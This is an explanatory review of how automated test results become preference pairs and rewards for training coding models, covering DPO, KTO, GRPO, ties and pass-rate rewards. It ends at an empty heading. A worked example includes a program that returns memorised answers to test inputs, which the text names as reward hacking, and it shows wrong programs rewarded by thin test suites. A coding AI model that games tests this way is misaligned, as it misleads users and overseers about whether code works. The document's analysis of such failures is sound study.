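# How Preference Pairs Built from Automated Test Results Shape What Coding Models Learn

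## How do test results become preference pairs, and what does a pair teach?

A coding model is a large language model that writes computer programs from plain-language descriptions. It generates a program piece by piece and assigns a probability to every program it could write. Training raises the probability of some programs and lowers that of others. After training the model on large amounts of text and code, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. Many then train the model on its own attempts, which works well for programming because a computer can run each attempt and check the output without anyone reading the code.

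One common way to use those checks is to build preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two programs for the same problem, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training on it makes the chosen program more likely relative to the rejected one. The technique came to coding from chatbots, where people read two answers and picked the better one. For code, developers replace the readers with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that each run the program on some input and compare the result with an expected answer. This takes little human work, but a person may prefer a program for many reasons, while a suite records only which outputs matched on a handful of inputs. Whether the model learns programming or only learns the tests depends on choices in building the pairs that can seem minor.

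### From a problem to a pair

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, used a procedure simple enough to serve as the standard case. They collected problems and example tests from programming practice and competition sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. For each problem, they sampled eight complete attempts, called rollouts, from the model they meant to train, which makes the data "on-policy". They extracted the code from each response and ran it on the tests. Responses with matching output became candidates for the chosen half of a pair, and the rest became candidates for the rejected half. They then picked one of each at random and left the other six unused. This produced roughly 3,000 pairs.

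In such a pipeline, the verifier, here the code that runs the test suite, labels each program pass or fail. Most pipelines use an all-tests rule. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's pass rate as the number of tests it passes divided by K, the number of tests for the problem, and sets the label to 1 if the pass rate is 1 and 0 otherwise. A program that fails one test in fifty therefore gets the same label as one that does not run.

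Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list `xs`, and the suite has five tests, with inputs `[1,2,3]`, `[5,1]`, `[4,9,7]`, `[-1,-5,-3]` and `[10,20,30,40]`. A model writes five programs.

| Program | What it does | Tests passed | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| B | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 5 of 5 | No: fails when the largest value repeats |
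| C | `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | 3 of 5 | No: one index away from correct |
| D | Looks up stored answers to four of the test inputs | 4 of 5 | No: solves nothing else |
| E | Crashes | 0 of 5 | No |

In program A, `set` removes duplicates, `sorted` puts the values in increasing order, and `[-2]` takes the second-to-last value. Program B doesn't remove duplicates, so given `[3,3,1]` it returns 3 instead of the correct answer, 1. B still passes every test because no list in the suite contains a repeated value.

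Under the all-tests rule, A and B pass while C, D and E fail, which makes six possible pairs. B is the chosen program in three of them, even though it is wrong. A pipeline that draws one pair at random, as Miao and colleagues' does, would therefore present a wrong program as the better one half the time on this problem. B is a false positive, a wrong program that the verifier passes. A false negative is a correct program that the verifier fails, as A would have been if the test writer had entered 5 as the expected answer for `[5,1]`.

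The three pairs that choose B differ in how harmful they are. B over E favours code that runs over code that crashes, and B over D favours a general method over stored answers. (D is a plain case of reward hacking, which means getting the reward by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task.) B over C is the most harmful. C removes duplicates but picks the wrong position, while B picks the right position but leaves the duplicates in. The label marks B as better but doesn't show which difference made it better, so training on the pair pushes the model towards the correct index and also away from `set`, the one part of C that the task needs.

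Ranking the programs by pass rate instead adds three pairs, for a total of nine. One of the added pairs prefers D, which returns four memorised answers, to C, which is one index away from correct. Both the pass-rate rule and the all-tests rule discard the pair of A and B as a tie. Of the ten possible pairs, this is the only one in which the programs differ just in how they handle repeated values, so it is the only one that would teach the missing case cleanly. If the test `[3,3,1]` is added, B, C, D and E all fail it, and only A passes every test. The all-tests rule then gives four pairs, all preferring A, including A over B.

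*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how often real suites resemble the five-test version. The researchers had models write programs as several separate functions, then tested each function on its own and ran the whole program on the dataset's suite. In a training set of 6,573 programs sampled from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a small open model, they counted 1,428 conflicts in which the program passed the suite but a function inside it failed its own tests. Some of these conflicts may not be false positives, because a model wrote the function-level tests. The researchers kept only tests that a reference solution passed, but such a test can still demand behaviour that the full task never requires. Even so, the count suggests that cases like B are not unusual.

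### What the training formula contains

Most of the work on pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older, longer method. In that method, developers first use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which an output with score r₁ is preferred to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and turns 0 into one half. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT.

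Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the model which best solves this penalised problem has a simple relation to the scores. Write x for the problem, y for a program, π(y|x) for the probability that the model being trained gives to that program, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. For the best model,

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) depends on the problem alone. Z(x) is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and since both programs in a pair answer the same problem, Z(x) cancels. What remains comes straight from the probabilities of the two models, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. Call the remaining term the implicit reward, h(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It measures how much more likely the program has become since training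 began. For a chosen program y⁺ and a rejected program y⁻, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )

averaged over all pairs. Training lowers this number by moving against its gradient:

∇L = −β · σ( h(y⁻) − h(y⁺) ) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) )

The final bracket sets the direction of the update, raising the log-probability of the chosen program and lowering that of the rejected one. The σ term in front is a weight that is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected program and shrinks towards 0 as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two programs' implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen program becomes less likely, as long as the rejected program's log-probability falls faster.

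The test suite determines which program in a pair is chosen and which is rejected, but neither formula includes the pass rate, which tests failed or the error message. At the first step of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has the same weight of one half. The pairs A over E, A over C and B over C therefore start with equal weight, even though E failed all five tests and C failed only two.

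Miao and colleagues see an advantage in DPO using only the order of two programs, not their scores. Earlier reinforcement learning on code relied on arbitrary, hand-set rewards, such as +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for code that does not compile. They add that a model trained on many coarse pairs learns finer distinctions by itself. Their example is a task where the program must return 0 if the digits of a list's smallest number have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One wrong program computes the digit sum correctly but swaps the two answers. Another checks whether the smallest number is itself odd. A rule-based reward scores the two equally, while the implicit reward after DPO is 1.05 higher for the program that swaps the answers.

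That ranking is sensible for anyone who has to repair the code, but counting passed tests would reverse it, since the inverted program is wrong on every input and the other is right on some, for instance when the smallest number is 12. Two hand-picked cases establish little about how reliably this happens. They make it plausible, though, that a model can learn from pairs an ordering that the tests do not contain, which is the optimistic view of the method.

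### Measuring the result

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes all the evaluation tests. It belongs to a family of measures, pass@k, for which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator. If c of n sampled programs pass, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, is estimated as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. The five programs above would score 2/5 on the original suite although only one of them is correct, so a thin suite can inflate the evaluation in just the way it corrupts the training. Hence the interest in benchmarks with more tests or newer problems:

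- HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each asking for one short function.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 500 simple Python tasks.
- HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse problems from those two and add dozens of times more tests.
- LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, which lets researchers evaluate a model on problems newer than its training data. The version that Li and colleagues used has 1,055, from May 2023 to April 2025.
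- BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call on many software libraries, with a harder subset called Hard.
- SWE-bench takes reported faults from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that the project's tests pass.

With these in hand one can ask what the rejected half of a pair contributes. Miao and colleagues trained three open models of about seven billion parameters in two ways from one dataset. In the first they used only the chosen programs and had the model imitate them, which is SFT on self-generated solutions that passed the tests. In the second they ran DPO on the full pairs. DPO raised pass@1 for all three models on HumanEval, MBPP and both "+" versions, twelve results out of twelve. Imitation raised one of the twelve, left two unchanged and lowered nine. For CodeQwen1.5 7B on HumanEval, the score went from 0.829 to 0.878 with DPO and to 0.793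 with imitation. (The paper's text describes imitation as an improvement, which its own figures do not bear out.)

On a benchmark of 164 problems, those changes amount to eight more solved and six fewer, so any single figure deserves little weight. The consistency across models is stronger evidence. A plausible reason for it is that the model wrote the chosen programs itself, so it learns little from copying them and more from the contrast with a failed attempt at the same problem. If so, the choice of rejected program matters about as much as the choice of preferred program.

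### Labels without partners

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version in which each output is labeled good or bad, and the loss compares its log-probability ratio, log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), with a reference point z instead of with the ratio of a paired output. Training increases σ(β(ratio − z)) for a good output and σ(β(z − ratio)) for a bad one. The reference point estimates how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point, so a good output's term does not improve if the model has only raised the ratios of all outputs alike. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging gains and losses from a reference point.

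KTO needs only a good or bad label for each program, which test results already provide. All five programs in the example could be used for training, with A and B labeled good and the rest bad. Separate weights for the two labels would correct for their unequal numbers. KTO can also use problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, which give DPO no pairs under the all-tests rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary and unbalanced labels, but expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

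The KTO paper's experiments used general conversational data, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models from one to thirty billion parameters. The benefit for code was slight. In the paper's comparison on one seven-billion-parameter model, HumanEval pass@1 was 30.9 percent with KTO and 30.1 percent with DPO. KTO also doesn't correct bad labels, so it would treat B as a good program, just as it would A.

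### Why evidence from reinforcement learning bears on pairs

A large share of the experiments on test-based training involve no explicit pairs. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of N rollouts for a problem, gives each a reward, and subtracts the group's mean reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. Leave the division aside for a moment and write rᵢ for the reward of rollout i and r̄ for the mean. Then

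rᵢ − r̄ = (1/N) Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Summing rᵢ over all N rollouts gives N·rᵢ and summing rⱼ gives N·r̄, so dividing the difference by N gives the left-hand side, rᵢ − r̄. The push on each rollout is therefore the average of its comparisons with every rollout in its group, and a comparison between equal rewards contributes nothing. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to show that its method, which compares rollouts two at a time, includes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation as a special case.

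The link between GRPO and DPO is even closer when rewards are only 0 or 1. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective, including the division, as a sum over every pairing of a correct rollout with an incorrect one. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also writes the gradient as an average over pairs of rollouts. The most direct statement is a theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which says that the GRPO and DPO gradients consist of the same terms and differ only in the positive weights on them. Each term is the gradient for a passing rollout minus the gradient for a failing one.

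For the five programs, the mean reward under the all-tests rule is 0.4, so A and B each receive +0.6 and C, D and E each receive −0.4 before the division. In the first DPO step over all six pairs, the weights are still equal. A and B each appear three times as chosen, and C, D and E each appear twice as rejected, so the pushes are in the ratio 3 to −2, the same as 0.6 to −0.4. Both methods push the false positive B upward as hard as the correct program A.

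Experimental results support reading GRPO as a method of comparison. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) cut the group to two rollouts, the smallest size that allows comparison. With pass or fail rewards, the two rollouts either form one preference pair or tie. They report that this version kept 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of sixteen, with an eighth of the rollouts and 21 percent of the training time.

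The analogy has limits, which affect how far reinforcement learning results can support claims about pairs. One is that GRPO, if the reward is the pass rate, weights each comparison by the difference in scores, while DPO uses only which program in each pair ranked higher. In the example, the mean pass rate is 0.68, so under GRPO the lookup table D receives +0.12 and the near-miss C receives −0.08. In the nine DPO pairs ranked by pass rate, C is chosen once and rejected three times, while D is chosen twice and rejected twice. D's pushes therefore cancel at the first step, so DPO doesn't directly raise it as GRPO would.

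The weights differ between problems too. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO multiplies the contrast between the average passing and average failing rollout by √(mn)/N, where m of the N rollouts passed and n failed. With eight rollouts, this factor is 0.5 if four pass and about 0.33 if only one does. A pipeline that keeps one pair per problem initially gives both problems equal weight. The theorem also leaves out clipping, which limits how far a single GRPO update can move the model.

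The larger difference is that DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs sampled before training starts, while GRPO samples new rollouts as the model changes. In DPO, the weight on each pair fades once the model ranks it correctly. In GRPO, if early updates make B more common, later groups contain more copies of B, which pass the suite again and get a positive advantage whenever something else in the group fails. A trick that the model first produces after a thousand updates can also enter the next GRPO group, but DPO can't train on it unless the developers stop and sample new pairs. Reinforcement learning experiments are therefore good evidence about which programs a labelling rule favours, but weaker evidence about how far pair training would move the model towards them.

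## What happens when every attempt passes or every attempt fails?

When all of a model's programs for a problem pass, or all of them fail, the all-tests rule yields only ties, and developers usually drop the problem. Developers also drop ties outside coding. For example, the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Dropping ties affects which problems the model is trained on, even though a tie has no winner to learn from.

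### How often a problem gives a pair

Let p be the probability that a single rollout passes the suite, and suppose a developer samples n rollouts independently. All of them pass with probability pⁿ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one usable pair is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one rollout passes | 2 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
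| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 34% | 96% |

Suppose a developer has 3,000 problems, with a third at p = 0.01, a third at 0.05 and a third at 0.5. Sampling eight rollouts per problem and keeping at most one pair from each would yield about 77 pairs from the hardest third, 337 from the next and 992 from the last. The problems at p = 0.5 would therefore supply 71 percent of the training data. Keeping every pair would tilt the data further toward them, because the expected number of pass-fail pairs per problem is n(n − 1)p(1 − p), which is 14 at p = 0.5 and 0.55 at p = 0.01.

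In the formula, p is the chance that a program passes the test suite, which can be higher than the chance that it solves the problem. If a model wrote only programs A and B for the second-largest-value task, every attempt would pass even though B is wrong. Some all-pass groups therefore occur because the suite has too few tests to catch the errors, and dropping those groups removes problems on which the model still makes mistakes.

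Nechnech and colleagues sampled eight programs from DeepSeek-Coder for each of 5,018 problems and kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem, which left 6,573 programs for training. If every problem contributed at least one program, then only 1,555 problems, or 31 percent, contributed both kinds, and the other 69 percent could not provide a pair for DPO. By the same calculation, 27 and 28 percent of problems contributed both kinds for two smaller Qwen models. Problems where every attempt passed or every attempt failed were probably more common here than in most pipelines, because the model only filled in functions outlined by a reference solution, and the researchers used a low sampling temperature, which makes attempts more alike.

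GRPO also learns nothing when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, since a group with equal rewards produces no update. A group of two, the size Wu and colleagues tested, has at most a 50 percent chance of containing both a pass and a failure. But GRPO samples new attempts each time it returns to a problem. If each attempt has a constant 1 percent chance of passing, ten visits with eight attempts each give a 55 percent chance of at least one mixed group, compared with 8 percent for a DPO dataset that samples eight attempts once.

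The simplest remedy is to sample more rollouts at the start, and 80 would give DPO the same odds. The resulting pairs are as trustworthy as any others from that test suite, but this takes a lot of compute. At p = 0.01, a developer needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one passing program, and no number is enough if the model cannot solve the problem at all.

The alternative is to order tied programs some other way, but a meaningless order harms the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, tried picking two programs at random and labeling one of them better. Pass@1 on HumanEval for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, fell from 48.8 to 22.6 percent. Some of those random pairs ranked a failing program above a passing one, so the result overstates the harm from arbitrary labels on true ties. But Chen and colleagues found that adding near-ties to ordinary DPO also lowered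 quality in translation and summarization. A tie-breaker therefore needs to track correctness or some other quality developers want.

### Preferring the faster program

When every program passes, running time is an obvious way to rank them. Code-Optimise, which Leonidas Gee and colleagues published in 2024, was an early method that built preference data for both correctness and speed from a model's own programs. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that it used only 384 MBPP training problems. When they reproduced it on eight models, pass@1 rose on MBPP for seven of them but fell on HumanEval for five, so the gains were largely limited to the benchmark that supplied the training problems. This comparison comes from a competing method's paper, and it does not separate the effect of the speed pairs from that of the narrow set of problems.

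CodeDPO applies the idea to far more problems. For each one, a separate model writes 15 programs along with tests. The method scores programs by the tests they pass, giving more weight to tests that high-scoring programs pass. It forms 93,000 correctness pairs from high- and low-scoring programs, discarding pairs with equal or nearly equal scores. To compare speed, it times all the programs on the tests that the top-scoring program passes, which it assumes are sound. Pairing the fastest program with the slowest adds 21,000 efficiency pairs.

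The trained models wrote faster code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as before, and between 20 and 45 percent of solutions became at least 10 percent faster. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared times only on problems that a model solved both before and after training, so the speed-up does not come from a change in which problems it solved. The paper has no run without the efficiency pairs, so their effect on correctness is unknown. The published algorithm also assigns the maximum running time to any program that fails a test, so the "slow" program in an efficiency pair may simply be wrong, which would make the pair another correctness pair.

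Even when timing is measured accurately, breaking ties by speed can favor the wrong program if the test suite misses important cases. In the second-largest-value example, B skips the step that removes duplicates, so it does less work than A on the suite's short lists and should finish sooner. Preferring B for its speed would teach the model to leave out the step that makes A correct. The same can happen whenever the code for a rare case takes time to run and no test covers that case. Among correct programs, speed is a separate merit and gives no information about correctness.

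Running times also need careful measurement because the differences are often small. In *SkelDPO*, Yu (2026) generated 300 correct programs for one problem from APPS, a large collection of programming tasks, and found that most ran between 1 and 1.5 times as fast as the slowest. Yu ran each program 50 times, excluded it if the standard deviation stayed at or above 1 percent of the mean, and repeated the process in five separate runs. Yu also dropped every problem with fewer than ten correct programs, so the speed pairs come from problems the model already solves fairly often. They therefore provide training data for easy problems where every attempt passes, but not for hard problems where every attempt fails.

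Yu's results give little evidence about whether training on pairs of fast and slow programs produces faster code. The Beyond@1 measure ranks a correct program's speed against reference solutions and gives a failed program 0. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct it rose from 24.2 to 45.0, but pass@1 on the same benchmark rose from 28.5 to 63.3. Dividing Beyond@1 by pass@1 gives an average speed score per solved problem of 0.85 before training and 0.71 after. Fast solutions may be harder to find for the newly solved problems, so the model has not necessarily become slower. But the rise in Beyond@1 came from solving more problems, and the training data also included pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

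### Training on a tie as a tie

Instead of inventing a winner, a developer can change the loss so that it accepts "no preference" as a label. The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO has no such outcome. If d is the first program's implicit reward minus the second's, their chances of winning, σ(d) and σ(−d), already add up to 1. Chen and colleagues replace Bradley-Terry with a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a winner must lead by a margin α:

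- The first program wins with probability σ(d − α).
- The second wins with probability σ(−d − α).
- They tie with the remaining probability, 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

They set α to log 3, so that the model gives two programs with equal implicit rewards a 50% chance of a tie. On a pair with a clear winner, training raises the winner's probability much as DPO does. On a tied pair, it raises the probability of a tie, which is highest when d, the difference between the two implicit rewards, is 0. The size and direction of that update depend on σ(α − d) − σ(α + d), so there is no update when d is 0, and otherwise the update moves d towards 0. They also tested a version based on Davidson's 1970 model, which behaves similarly but moves d towards 0 less strongly.

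At the first step of training every implicit reward is 0, so a tied pair has no effect. It starts to matter only when updates from other pairs have given the two programs different rewards. Tied pairs therefore keep the model from learning preferences that the labels don't support, rather than teaching it new solutions. Models trained without ties do seem to learn unsupported preferences. After ordinary DPO on clear translation pairs alone, the model's implied preference on held-out ties was usually close to 0 or 1, as if one translation were plainly better. At the weakest setting of the drift penalty, a Rao-Kupper classifier built on that model recognised 33 percent of ties. Training with the Rao-Kupper loss and tied pairs raised this to 72 percent, though accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 percent. Translation and summarization quality was about the same as with ordinary DPO on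 clear pairs, and the model drifted less from its reference.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a loss of the same form in *TODO*, with a margin of 0.5. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on general chat data in which up to 30 percent of pairs were ties. They report better results than DPO even when the data contains no ties, so some of the benefit may come from the margin, which makes the loss push harder on clear pairs, rather than from the ties.

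Neither group tested the loss on programs checked by running them. The nearest evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In slides for a later version of the work, Chen describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on it, with ties drawn at random from problems on which all eight samples were correct, as in an all-pass coding problem. Chen reports better performance and attributes it to the model keeping more of its correct answers. The approach is plausible for code, where a task often has several good solutions. A false positive would do limited harm, since a tie between A and B only keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. The loss is of little use for all-fail groups, because it depends only on the difference d and so treats two wrong programs exactly as it treats two correct ones.

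### When every program fails

When every attempt fails, there is no passing program to prefer, and remedies differ in what they use instead. Many failing programs pass some tests, so one option is to prefer whichever passes more. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this on LiveCodeBench, sampling two programs at a time from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They broke ties by preferring the program with fewer compilation or runtime errors. This tiebreaker helps only with failures, because programs that pass every test have no such errors.

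Counting crashes is a weak guide to correctness. Suppose one program is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` with the last bracket missing, and another returns 0 for every list. Neither passes any of the five tests. The first is one character from a full solution but doesn't compile, so the rule ranks the second higher. It would also rank a program that catches every error and returns a default value above one that crashes on the same inputs, although neither gives the right answer. In other cases the ranking is sensible, such as when a program crashes because its author misunderstood the input format. The experiment does not establish how often each kind of case occurs.

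After three rounds of sampling and DPO with these labels, pass@1 rose from 56.1 to 57.6 percent on easy problems, from 3.8 to 14.5 on medium ones and from 6.9 to 8.7 on hard ones. The researchers' own method, which adds a bonus for comparisons unlike earlier ones, reached 62.5, 18.8 and 9.7 percent. The large gain on medium problems is hard to interpret because the starting model, oddly, did worse on them than on hard ones. The main text also includes no run without the crash rule, so the gains could come entirely from pairs that differ in tests passed.

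Another option is to add a correct program from elsewhere. When training two Qwen models, Nechnech and colleagues added a validated reference solution to each of their 5,018 problems, so even a problem where every attempt failed had one good example. Preference pairs built this way track correctness as well as the test suite does. They left the reference solutions out when training DeepSeek-Coder because programs from another source made its results worse.

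KTO can use failing programs without pairing them. On a problem where every program fails, it lowers the probability of the sampled failures without indicating what should replace them. If the model solves the problem 1 percent of the time and the lost probability spreads in proportion over its other programs, about 99 percent of it goes to other wrong answers. Real updates don't spread probability this evenly, because what the model learns on one problem affects others. On a problem where every program passes, KTO reinforces what the model already does.

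In the comparison by Nechnech and colleagues, KTO did little better than DPO despite having extra data. For DeepSeek-Coder, unpaired programs made up roughly half of the 6,573 available to KTO, yet KTO beat DPO on one benchmark, lost on two and tied on four. Across all three models and seven benchmarks, KTO won seven comparisons, lost six and tied eight. The two methods also used different losses and learning rates, so these results do not isolate the value of the unpaired programs. In a separate run with a function-level version of KTO, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.7 to 4.9 percent when the researchers multiplied the weight on failing programs by 2.5, which is a reason for caution about emphasizing failures.

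## Should a program that passes some tests be preferred to one that passes fewer?

Preferring the failing program that passes more tests assumes that the extra passes make it a better program to learn from. If so, partial credit offers much more data. Eight failing rollouts with eight different pass rates give no pairs under the all-tests rule and 28 under a ranking by pass rate. Reinforcement learning has the same shortage. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and an all-tests reward, the rollouts in 60 to 70 percent of groups typically all received the same reward, which gave no training signal. Pass rates vary enough to make up for this. Li and colleagues examined groups containing at least two different pass rates and found three or more in 77.5 percent of them.

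A pass rate measures the share of test inputs a program handles, which may have little to do with how much of the program needs fixing. The lookup table D, which passes more tests than the near-miss C, is made up, but Li and colleagues give a real example. The task was to return, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time. Another had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but Li and colleagues judged it the more useful starting point. A reward based on pass rate pushes the model towards the first program and away from the second.

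### Pairs with a minimum pass rate

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AceCoder*, tried to keep the extra pairs and discard the doubtful ones. They sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and ran them on suites that averaged about 16 tests. Write s₁ for the pass rate of the chosen program and s₂ for that of the rejected one. They kept a pair only if

s₁ > s₂ + 0.4, s₁ > 0.8 and s₂ > 0

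The two programs' pass rates must differ by at least 0.4 because a small difference may not mean that one program is more accurate. The floor of 0.8 keeps mostly wrong programs from being chosen. The last condition excludes programs that pass no tests, since many of those failed because of a small syntax error or a missing software package. On a suite of 16 tests, the chosen program must pass at least 13, and a program that passes all 16 can be paired with one that passes between 1 and 9.

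This rule yields no pairs from the five programs for the second-largest-value task. Only A and B exceed 0.8. C trails them by exactly 0.4 and D by 0.2, neither of which is enough, and E is excluded because it passes nothing. The rule avoids the harmful pairs D over C and B over C, but it loses A over C, in which the preferred program is correct. It also yields no pairs for a problem on which the best rollout passes 80 percent of the tests or fewer, so it leaves out many of the hard problems that make partial credit attractive.

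Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on 307,509 pairs from 46,618 problems. The pairs clearly carried useful information. When the reward model picked one of 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score across several benchmarks was 47.7 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the single program Llama produced by always choosing its most probable next token. But the researchers did not compare their cutoffs with any others, and when they trained models directly on test results, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. That reward did better than the reward model for two of their three starting models. This is weak evidence about the cutoffs, however, because a reward model can make mistakes that running the tests cannot.

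Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *CodeScaler*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 24,000 programming problems, saved the rollouts from the last 150 of 250 steps, and formed 52,574 pairs under the all-tests rule. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem. They compared the reward model trained on this data with a variant for which any program with a pass rate above 0.7 counted as good. They used each reward model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning and, separately, to pick the best of eight programs. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, and only the two rows for the same use are comparable.

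| Use of the reward model | Good programs pass | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | All tests | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | Over 70% | 24.20 | 35.04 | 71.09 | 21.44 | 37.94 |
| Best of eight | All tests | 41.29 | 36.82 | 80.09 | 13.33 | 42.88 |
| Best of eight | Over 70% | 40.84 | 35.88 | 79.64 | 13.28 | 42.41 |

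The strict rule has a slightly higher average score both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of eight programs. In reinforcement learning, its lead comes almost entirely from the simple tasks in MBPP. The looser rule did better on CodeContests and Codeforces, and without MBPP it would average 26.9 against the strict rule's 26.1. In picking the best of eight, the strict rule leads on all four benchmarks, by between 0.05 and 0.94 points.

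Zhu and colleagues blame weaker labels, because a program with a high pass rate may still contain logical errors that incomplete tests miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because incomplete tests also miss errors in the programs that the strict rule labels good, and a program with a pass rate of 0.75 has an error that the tests did catch. The more important problem may be that the variant had no examples of the difference between finished and nearly finished code. If the variant drew its rejected programs from those at or below 0.7, it never paired a correct program with one that passed three quarters of the tests.

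### Pass rate as the reward

Li and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and held back 403 newer problems for testing. Every run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They repeated the experiment on the DeepSeek model with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), a method related to GRPO that compares each rollout with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

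The table gives the average pass@k on the test problems, in percent, with the all-tests reward first and the pass-rate reward second.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 50.6 / 50.0 | 54.3 / 53.1 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 50.7 / 50.3 | 54.8 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
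| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 54.9 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 26.9 / 26.6 | 28.8 / 27.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

The all-tests reward beats the pass-rate reward in 15 of the 16 comparisons. At pass@1 the two are nearly equal except on Qwen3-4B. The gap is more consistent at pass@16, where the pass-rate reward trails by 1.7 to 2.3 points in every row. Partial credit is supposed to help with problems the model rarely solves, and that help should show up at pass@16.

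Still, models trained with the two rewards solved mostly the same problems. For the first model under GRPO, the two training runs had the same outcome on 97 percent of the training problems, counting a problem as solved if any sampled program passed. On the test set, the model trained with the all-tests reward solved 15 problems that the partial-credit model did not, and the partial-credit model solved 8 that the all-tests model did not. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The results are good evidence that partial credit brought no lasting gain, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

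The pass-rate reward did speed up early training under GRPO, but it later lost its lead. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge the small differences between partial passes when few programs pass every test. They also tried to keep the early benefit by using pass rates for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward afterwards. This gave 40.6 percent at pass@1 and 57.8 percent at pass@16, almost exactly what the all-tests reward gave alone. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4 and 55.3 percent. These results are all for Python contest problems, and the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.

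### Does a higher pass rate point towards a solution?

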